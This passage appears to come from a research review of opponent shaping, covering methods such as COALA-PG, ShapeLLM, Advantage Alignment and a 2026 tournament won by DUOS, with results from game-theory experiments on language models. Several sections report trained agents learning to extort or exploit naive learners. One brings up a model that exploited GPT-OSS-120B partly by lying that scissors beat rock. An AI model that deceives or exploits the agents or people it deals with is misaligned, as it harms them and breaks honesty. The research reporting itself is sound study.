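M-FOS also has a technical flaw in how it handles parallel games. Reinforcement learners usually play many games at once and make one update based on the average. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, a 2024 paper by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, shows that if the learner plays B games in parallel, the teacher's action in one of them contributes only about 1/B of the learner's update. But that update changes how the learner plays in all B games from then on.

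Their method, COALA-PG, therefore credits an action with

(1/B) · (teacher's remaining payoff in this game and episode) + (1/B) · Σ (teacher's payoff in later episodes)

where the sum covers all B games. M-FOS leaves out the first 1/B and so gives the current episode B times too much weight.

For example, suppose the learner plays 16 games at once. By cooperating in one of them, the teacher loses 1 now but changes the learner's update enough to gain 0.2 later in each of the 16 games. Cooperating is worth it because the later gains total 3.2. COALA-PG credits the action with −1/16 + 0.2 = 0.14, so the teacher becomes more likely to repeat it. M-FOS credits it with −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so the teacher learns not to cooperate. The larger the batch, the less weight M-FOS gives to the teacher's influence on the learner relative to the teacher's immediate payoff.

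Unlike LOLA, COALA-PG doesn't need the learner's parameters or the derivatives of the learner's update. Meulemans and colleagues note that LOLA's derivatives give more detailed guidance when its model of the learner is accurate, but can do harm when it isn't.

### Why mixed partners lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also give a three-part explanation of when selfish teachers come to cooperate. They studied a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, using memory-one strategies and exact payoff formulas.

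1. A teacher facing naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting. The strategies it learns closely fit Press and Dyson's formulas.
2. Two extortioners that keep learning become cooperative. Each one's strategy makes cooperating more profitable for the other, so both gradually cooperate more.
3. A teacher that meets both kinds of partner gets both pressures at once. Naive learners draw it away from constant defection towards extortion, and other teachers draw it from extortion towards cooperation.

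Without naive learners, the teachers could not stop defecting against each other. Each teacher's parameters stayed fixed within a lifetime, so no teacher saw another learn, and none discovered that rewarding cooperation would benefit it.

Adding naive learners changes the equilibria. A teacher that always defects would do better to reward learners for trying cooperation, by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only the learner cooperated. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't one either, because another strategy teaches naive learners faster. Teachers that started from tit-for-tat moved to a strategy that taught faster, but still cooperated fully with each other.

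The same account explains why LOLA cooperates with copies of itself even though its calculations assume a naive partner. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's real strategy. If LOLA looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, so LOLA is in effect dealing with another teacher. When Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA look 20 updates ahead, the simulated learner no longer resembled the real partner. Two such agents tried to extort each other, and both received low rewards. Looking further ahead made the outcome worse until the researchers added back the ordinary gradient against the real partner.

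They then tested COALA-PG with neural networks that learn from sampled games. Three quarters of the partners were naive learners and the rest were other teachers, and the teachers were not given their partner's type. COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. In the same test, M-FOS agents ended up defecting against each other. When a COALA-PG agent trained with an M-FOS agent instead, both earned about 0.85 a round, which means each cooperated about 85 percent of the time.

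The results were similar in CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game in which players can also zap each other. COALA-PG left more of the cleaning to naive learners, but they still earned more than they did with other teachers. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less. Each naive learner in the mixed groups started as a copy of a current teacher, because learning the game from scratch takes too long to fit into one lifetime.

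### Learners that adapt without an update

All these methods assign the roles in advance. Naive learners update often, and teachers update only after observing a whole lifetime. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, removes this distinction. Their agents use *sequence models*, neural networks that take as input everything that has happened so far in an episode. These networks can change their behaviour in response to that input while their parameters stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*.

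Each agent played episodes of 100 rounds. Half the episodes were against another learning agent, and half were against a partner with a randomly chosen memory-one strategy. The agents did not know which they were facing and had to work it out from the partner's moves. The researchers used A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and a new algorithm called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent predicts how play will continue for the next 15 rounds after each possible action, then shifts its choices towards the actions with better predicted payoffs. The idea comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.

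Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random partners or told them whom they were facing. In either case, the agents no longer had to identify a partner from its behaviour, so they had no reason to learn to adapt during an episode.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random partners. It learned to identify a partner's strategy and settle on the best response within the episode.
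2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be led.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the episode, and their parameter updates then made this behaviour permanent.

Every agent in the full experiment therefore learns within an episode and teaches across episodes. The experimenter doesn't have to supply a naive learner, because the random partners force each agent to stay adaptable.

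The third stage was reliable with PPI but not with A2C. The A2C pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some then fell back into mutual defection. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25 a round against its frozen partner, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the PPI extortioner averaged only about 0.9. The experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma and use small networks.

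## When the learner is a language model

The small networks in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* adapted both within an episode and through lasting changes to their parameters. A large language model can adapt in the same two ways, but it starts with tendencies from its earlier training. It adapts *in context* by responding to the results of earlier rounds, which are part of the text it receives before each move. This adaptation is lost when a new game starts with a blank record. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to change the model's parameters, or *weights*, and those changes remain after the game.

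### Adapting in context

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, studied only adaptation in context. They had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games and told them the number of rounds in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against one programmed partner that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, so it earned 90 points and its partner earned 10. With a copy of itself, GPT-4 cooperated throughout.

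This behaviour amounts to grim trigger, and it makes GPT-4 a difficult learner. A tit-for-tat teacher that defected once by mistake would lose GPT-4's cooperation for the rest of the game. Defecting is the equilibrium when both players know which round is last, but GPT-4 does not seem to have reasoned this way. It played no differently in the last round, or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Other models take the future into account. When Liu and colleagues showed the models in *Coopshift* identical records of past play, the models' choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible future rounds.

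Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected, even when the partner then cooperated for nine rounds. GPT-4 started cooperating again when they told it that the other player could make mistakes. When they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which is the best response to a partner that never punishes defection.

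GPT-4 also failed to take turns in battle of the sexes. Its partner alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred, even though it could correctly predict the partner's moves from round 5 on. It began to alternate once the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt helped GPT-4 and its human partners coordinate in battle of the sexes and slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

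These models are now several generations old. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests four newer models and reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation still varies between providers and between generations of models.

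In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games and found that longer records of past play reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 92.1 percent when it could see two past rounds to 20.6 percent when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both stay in the record and encourage more defection. This could be a problem for teachers such as Godfather, which punish for one round and then forgive, because the learner may keep reacting to the punishment long after it has ended.

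### A teacher for learners that update their weights

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied learners that adapt by updating their weights. Their method, ShapeLLM, is a version of M-FOS and Shaper for language models. The teacher and the learner were both copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and used PPO to train small sets of added weights.

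A model makes a move by producing a single *token*, a short unit of text, such as "C" or "D". Any other token is illegal, so the player receives a penalty one point below the game's lowest payoff and the round isn't recorded. The learner's prompt contains the rules, the payoffs and both players' moves in the previous round. The teacher's prompt also contains a count of how often each outcome has occurred, for example one round of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection. These counts give the teacher a memory of earlier episodes without lengthening the prompt as play continues.

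The training repeats the following steps:

1. The teacher and the learner play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel games.
2. The learner updates its weights to raise its own payoff per episode.
3. They play four more episodes, with the learner updating after each. The teacher's counts carry over from one episode to the next.
4. The teacher updates its weights to raise its total payoff over all five episodes.

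The teacher sees only the players' moves, not the learner's weights. In the baseline, two naive learners play each other and both update after every episode.

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table shows the average payoff per round with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column gives the number of training runs with different random seeds, first for the baseline and then for the teacher.

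| Game | Two naive learners | Teacher | Its learner | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 ± 0.00 each | 3.96 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 5, 5 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 ± 0.09 and 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | −0.99 ± 0.01 | 5, 5 |
| Chicken | 2.00 ± 0.58 each | 2.98 ± 0.01 | 1.01 ± 0.01 | 10, 5 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 ± 0.52 each | 3.96 ± 0.02 | 3.96 ± 0.02 | 10, 5 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 ± 0.00 each | 5.88 ± 0.03 | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 10, 5 |

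### Exploiting the learner

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The averages imply that the teacher defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96 percent of rounds. As with Shaper, the teacher earned more than it could have through true extortion, which would bring at most 3.67 per round in this game.

The learner was cooperative from the start, so the teacher mainly had to keep it from learning to defect. Early in training, the teacher sharply reduced its own cooperation. It then held that level for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly to almost nothing.

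In chicken, a player gets 3 for going straight when the other swerves, 2 if both swerve and 1 for swerving alone, and each player loses 5 in a crash. Every baseline run ended with one player always giving way, but the interval is wide because which player gave way varied between runs. Early in training, the teacher stopped swerving, and the learner gave way to it, as Q-learners did to Bully.

In matching pennies, the teacher won more than 99 percent of rounds, so the learner must have been following a pattern that the teacher could predict. The learner had not settled on one side, because heads and tails came up equally often.

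The teacher's extra information does not explain these results. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still earned 1, and in matching pennies both still averaged close to zero. In chicken, the player with the counts got its preferred outcome in 80 percent of runs. But when the researchers changed the letters for its opponent's moves, which changed how often the opponent initially swerved, the player with the counts always gave way. A ShapeLLM teacher facing the same opponent earned almost the maximum.

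### Learners with different starting points

Garcia Segura and colleagues also used letters to vary how cooperative the learner was at the start. They searched 325 pairs of capital letters for labels that would make an untrained model cooperate about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. They could only approximate these targets, so the second column below shows the actual starting rate, averaged over the prompt for the first round and the prompts for the four possible previous outcomes. The results are for the prisoner's dilemma, with five seeds per row.

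| Target | Actual average | Teacher's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 3.99 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| 50% | 66% | 3.95 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| 25% | 33% | 3.98 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.07 |

The teacher cooperated for longer with learners that mostly defected at first, but it eventually exploited all of them. In chicken and matching pennies, the teachers also earned nearly the maximum, whatever the learner's starting point.

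ShapeLLM therefore doesn't need a learner that cooperates most of the time at first. But the researchers trained a new teacher for each learner and chose some of the training settings for each pairing, so the test is little evidence of whether a finished teacher could handle an unfamiliar learner. If the reported probabilities list the learner's own move first, as the prompts do, the learners were also all forgiving at first, and even the least cooperative one had a 75 percent chance of cooperating again right after the teacher had defected on it.

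Rewording the prompt made more difference. When the researchers presented the payoffs as a table, the teacher earned 3.50 ± 0.16 and the learner 0.53 ± 0.09. When they listed the moves in reverse order, both players initially cooperated in 99 percent of rounds, and in some runs neither tried anything else. They had to add a reward for varied play early in training, after which the teacher earned 3.99.

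### A teacher with a reason to cooperate

In the stag hunt, nine of the ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare. With a teacher, both players hunted stag in almost every round of all five runs. The players' interests did not conflict, and a Bully that always hunted stag would have given the learner the same incentive.

The average payoffs of 5.88 and 2.86 come from the modified prisoner's dilemma, in which Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the teacher's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left all other payoffs unchanged, including the learner's. These averages imply that both players cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds. The teacher's score is high because of the raised payoff, and the same play would have earned it about 3 under the original payoffs.

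The learner could still gain 1 by defecting when the teacher cooperated, so the teacher still had to get it to cooperate. But the teacher no longer faced a dilemma. In the ordinary game, a teacher whose learner cooperates earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and the teacher in the first experiment defected almost every time. In the modified game, defecting still earns the teacher 4, but cooperating earns it 6. The experiment shows that a teacher that already prefers mutual cooperation can bring it about. It is a weaker test than the ordinary dilemma because it doesn't show that a teacher seeking its own payoff would do so.

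The researchers also considered rewarding the teacher with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating then raises the teacher's reward by 2 whatever the learner does, so in equilibrium the teacher cooperates and the learner defects. A bonus given only for mutual cooperation avoids this, because the teacher still earns more by defecting when the learner defects.

### Cooperating without being exploited

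*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, describes agents that learned to reciprocate without changes to the game's payoffs. Here too, learning changed the models' weights. The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, all the models initially earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but training made them defect more.

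The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which also accounts for how each move affects the other player. In half the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself. The trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents earned exactly 1 per round.

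A harder game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. Their combined payoff is highest when they are honest about their hands and give all the coins to the winner, which earns each of them 50 a round on average. The table shows each agent's average payoff.

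| How the agent was trained | With a copy of itself | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| On its own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On the sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The Advantage Alignment agent gave up some of the gains from cooperation, but greedy agents could barely exploit it. It was also not entirely fair to agents trained on summed payoffs, earning 44.9 while they earned 37.1.

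To see how the agent would affect a learner, Piche and colleagues froze its weights and trained a new model against it. The new model was trained to maximize only its own payoff, and it learned to cooperate because that was the best response. The frozen agent thus works as a committed teacher, much like Godfather.

The result was very different when the frozen opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly. Over three runs, the new model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The same happened in a single run against GPT-5 nano. Both opponents could still adapt in context, but a learner that kept updating its weights exploited them anyway.

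In the prisoner's dilemma, the untrained model behaved similarly when told to play tit-for-tat to the model trained with Advantage Alignment, but it did not cooperate robustly in the more complex games. Training with Advantage Alignment also sometimes failed. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, and another model, Olmo 3 7B, began producing malformed output in all three runs with the same settings. Training also requires access to the other player's payoffs, although the finished agent does not.

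## A tournament of shaping methods and a learned update rule, November 2026

The inventors of LOLA, M-FOS, Shaper and similar methods tested them in different formats, mostly against naive learners and a few rivals, so the methods' scores are hard to compare. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues entered nine learning agents in a tournament of up to five games each. The tournament appears to be the widest direct comparison of shaping methods so far. Their own entry, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), came first overall.

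### A rule for changing strategy

Shaper uses a single network both to play and to adapt to the learner, while DUOS uses two. One small network holds its strategy, which is a probability of cooperating in each of five situations: the first round of a match, and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The second network holds the *update rule*, which changes the strategy after every match. The rule is fixed after training. DUOS starts with a random strategy against each new opponent, so everything it learns about that opponent comes from applying the rule.

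After a match, the rule takes four numbers for each situation:

- the share of rounds spent in it
- how often the opponent cooperated in it
- DUOS's own probability of cooperating
- DUOS's average payoff

It also uses DUOS's payoff matrix, its average payoff in the match and a memory of earlier matches. It has no access to the opponent's payoffs, strategy or way of learning.

For each situation, the rule produces a number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the log-odds of cooperating, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of cooperating. Adding 1 raises p from 50 to 73 percent, or from 90 to 96 percent. Lee and colleagues built the rule so that swapping the names of the two actions makes no difference. It therefore has to identify the cooperative action from the payoffs, and it can play games it has never trained on.

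### Training the rule

Lee and colleagues trained the rule to raise DUOS's average payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. They could have calculated how each weight in the rule affects every later match, but that requires taking derivatives through both players' learning, and small effects can grow out of control. If each update amplified a disturbance by 10 percent, 100 updates would amplify it by a factor of almost 14,000.

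They used trial and error instead, adding random noise to the rule's changes and playing four lifetimes from the same starting strategies. They then weighted each change by G − b, where G is DUOS's payoff from the later matches of that lifetime and b is the average of G in the other three. If the four values of G are 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.4, changes in the last lifetime get a weight of 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, and the rule becomes more likely to make those changes again. This calculation treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment, as M-FOS does.

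The results depend on the choice of training partners. At first, DUOS spent 40 percent of its training with copies of itself, 40 percent with naive learners, 10 percent with players that almost always cooperated, and 10 percent with players that almost always defected. When two copies met, each was credited with the average of their payoffs, so the training directly rewarded the rule for cooperating with itself.

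Six further rounds of training made DUOS harder to exploit in matching pennies. In each, Lee and colleagues froze the rule and trained an *exploiter* to earn as much as possible against it. The exploiter could read DUOS's current strategy before choosing its own. The team then trained the rule against a mixture of exploiters, copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. This cut a newly trained exploiter's advantage in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144 per round of play, but made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

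### Entrants and scoring

In the four matrix games, each pair played lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match, and most agents updated their strategies only between matches. Coin Game used 16 episodes of 16 steps. DUOS trained separately for matching pennies and Coin Game, but used its prisoner's dilemma rule in chicken and stag hunt.

The entrants did not compete with the same information.

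| Entrant | What it could use in the matrix games |
|---|---|
| DUOS | Its own payoffs and the last match |
| Shaper, COALA-PG | Every round so far |
| M-FOS | The opponent's exact strategy |
| M-FOS, history version | The moves in the last match |
| LOLA, POLA | The last match and both players' payoffs |
| Reciprocator | The opponent's exact strategy and payoffs, plus practice matches |
| Naive learner | The opponent's exact strategy |

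DUOS had less to go on than most of its rivals, though Shaper and COALA-PG managed without even a payoff matrix.

An entrant's score in a game is its average payoff per round over all its opponents, excluding matches against copies of itself. To combine games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that the best entrant gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, DUOS had the best score, 2.18, and COALA-PG had the worst, 1.54. M-FOS scored 1.91, which becomes (1.91 − 1.54)/(2.18 − 1.54), or 0.58.

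| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – | – |
| POLA | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – | – |
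| M-FOS, history version | 0.29 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| COALA-PG | 0.00 | – | – | – | – | – |

### Winning pairings and winning the tournament

DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma even though six of its eight opponents outscored it in their matches. It lost those matches by at most 0.27 a round, and it earned 3.96 a round against the naive learner. M-FOS outscored all eight of its opponents but came fourth. It won one match by 1.05 to 1.04, which left both players close to the payoff for mutual defection.

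The reverse happened in stag hunt, where DUOS outscored every opponent but came fifth of seven. A player can outscore its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, so DUOS's wins showed that DUOS and its opponents had failed to coordinate. M-FOS came first by hunting stag with nearly everyone.

In chicken, M-FOS and Shaper hardly ever swerved, so they earned 3.9 a round against the naive learner but almost nothing against each other, and they finished near the bottom. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only with naive learners. DUOS didn't swerve against them either, so it earned about 0.1 a round in those pairings. The naive learner did swerve, earned about 1 a round against each of them and came second.

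An agent's rank can fall even when its score rises. Before Shaper joined the chicken tournament, DUOS was first of six with 1.81. When Lee and colleagues replaced its rule with one trained on chicken, its score rose to 2.11 but it fell to third. With the new rule, DUOS gave way to opponents that went straight, which raised its own score but raised theirs more. M-FOS's score, for example, rose from 1.60 to 2.31.

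### What happens to a naive learner, and to a copy

When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent.

A naive learner might end up cooperating because DUOS's final strategy makes cooperation worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting again with the same learner and having DUOS play its final strategy from the first match onwards, without updating it.

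| | DUOS updates its strategy | DUOS plays its final strategy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation rate, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's payoff, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's payoff, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final strategy teaches the learner to defect, so the learner's cooperation must come from the way DUOS changes over the 50 matches. The learner stores its strategy as log-odds, which may help to keep it cooperating, because its gradient is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of cooperating. That factor is about 25 times smaller at 99 percent than at 50 percent. Once DUOS has led the learner close to full cooperation, the learner may therefore be slow to react when DUOS starts to defect.

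Lee and colleagues call the result consistent with opponent shaping. The test doesn't show whether DUOS was responding to this particular learner or following a sequence of changes that works on naive learners in general. Replaying the same sequence against a different learner would help distinguish these explanations.

As with Shaper, this goes beyond extortion, because the learner earned less than its security level of 1.

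When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds over the whole lifetime and in 99.8 percent by the end. Rules from separate training runs cooperated in much the same way. DUOS had the highest average self-play score of the entrants, but the comparison favours it because the M-FOS entrant had never trained with another M-FOS. A version of M-FOS that had done so, which was not in the tournament, scored slightly higher than DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma.

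### Ordinary learning in Coin Game

Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues gave DUOS a simpler rule that multiplies the steps of an ordinary policy-gradient learner by a number between −1 and 1. The number can depend on which coins the players last collected. A negative number would make DUOS unlearn behavior that had just brought it a reward, which might help it influence a partner.

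After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS became an ordinary learner. Its third place out of five is therefore not evidence for or against learned shaping. Lee and colleagues think the form of the rule was too restrictive. The multipliers also ended at the top of their allowed range, so larger steps might have produced even higher payoffs.

### Entrants that failed their checks

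Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result for each rival that had a comparable one. They wrote down in advance almost all the criteria for passing.

| Method | Result of the check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | Passed in 1 of 3 runs with the published settings, 0 of 3 with those in the released code | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Passed in 0 of 6 runs | Excluded |
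| Shaper | Passed in matching pennies, fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma | Entered with a warning |
| Reciprocator | Passed in the prisoner's dilemma with its released code, inconclusive in Coin Game | Entered, with a warning in Coin Game |
| COALA-PG | Passed when trained only with naive learners, failed with mixed partners | Entered in the prisoner's dilemma only |

These failures don't prove that the original results were wrong. Advantage Alignment has no released code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, and its paper doesn't state the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method and guess the payoffs. But excluding the two methods might have changed the top of the ranking, because both were designed to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

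COALA-PG's last place should also be interpreted cautiously, because the version in the tournament had trained only with naive learners, not with the mix of partners that led it to cooperate in the original experiments.

The format suited some entrants better than others. Shaper's inventors used matches of 100 rounds, and Lee and colleagues' own check suggests Shaper is somewhat weaker in matches of 20. Reciprocator needs about 25 episodes to influence a partner in Coin Game, but the tournament allowed only 16.

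Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, observed that most such comparisons are made to promote a new algorithm. When they compared 11 algorithms in 13 families of games, plain Q-learning was one of the two best, ahead of several more complicated methods. Lee and colleagues also had a new algorithm to promote, DUOS, but they reported results that hurt it. After working out the first scores, they added Shaper to the game of chicken, which moved DUOS from first place to third.

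### Lessons from Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournaments of this kind around 1980 and described them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In the first, 14 programs and a random player played 200-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 2.52 points a round, and it won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Researchers have argued ever since about what the tournaments showed.

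Tit-for-tat can never earn more than its opponent in a match. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) ranked the programs in the first tournament by pairings won, and tit-for-tat fell from first place to last. They also divided the programs into three groups, with a final between the group winners. Across all possible ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these contests and another program won 30 percent.

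Lee and colleagues compare DUOS's victory with tit-for-tat's, since both won on total payoff while losing or drawing most of their pairings. The resemblance is limited, because tit-for-tat earned the full payoff for mutual cooperation with many of its opponents, while DUOS averaged only 1.83 a round with the six opponents that outscored it.

Scoring the tournament by cooperation would also have changed DUOS's rating. The naive learner earned less with DUOS than with any of its other seven partners. It earned most with LOLA, at 2.60 a round. LOLA got 2.90, and their joint payoff was the highest of any pairing with the naive learner. DUOS did far better when measured only by the learner's cooperation rate.

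Axelrod found that two of the weaker programs largely decided the order of the leaders in the first tournament, and called them *kingmakers*. Reciprocator had a similar effect in 2026. Its very low score in stag hunt stretched the scale, so DUOS's fifth place counted as 0.73. Rescoring the published pairings without Reciprocator puts DUOS level with the naive learner at the bottom of that game. DUOS's mean over the five games falls from 0.82 to about 0.64, and Shaper's from 0.71 to about 0.66. DUOS's overall lead therefore depends on including Reciprocator, although its first place in the prisoner's dilemma does not.

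Axelrod's results also depended on the other entrants and on luck. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant that had originally come third won 31 percent. Tit-for-tat remained the most frequent winner when up to four newer strategies joined. In a field of 272 strategies, it finished outside the top 16, most of which had come from automated training. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 runs of a tournament with 176 strategies.

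Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common from one tournament to the next. Harrington, an eighth-place program that exploited weaker ones, spread for about 200 generations, then died out as those weaker programs disappeared. Lee and colleagues did not run such a simulation, but DUOS might fare better, since it would still have won the prisoner's dilemma without the naive learner, and two copies of it earn 2.93 a round together.
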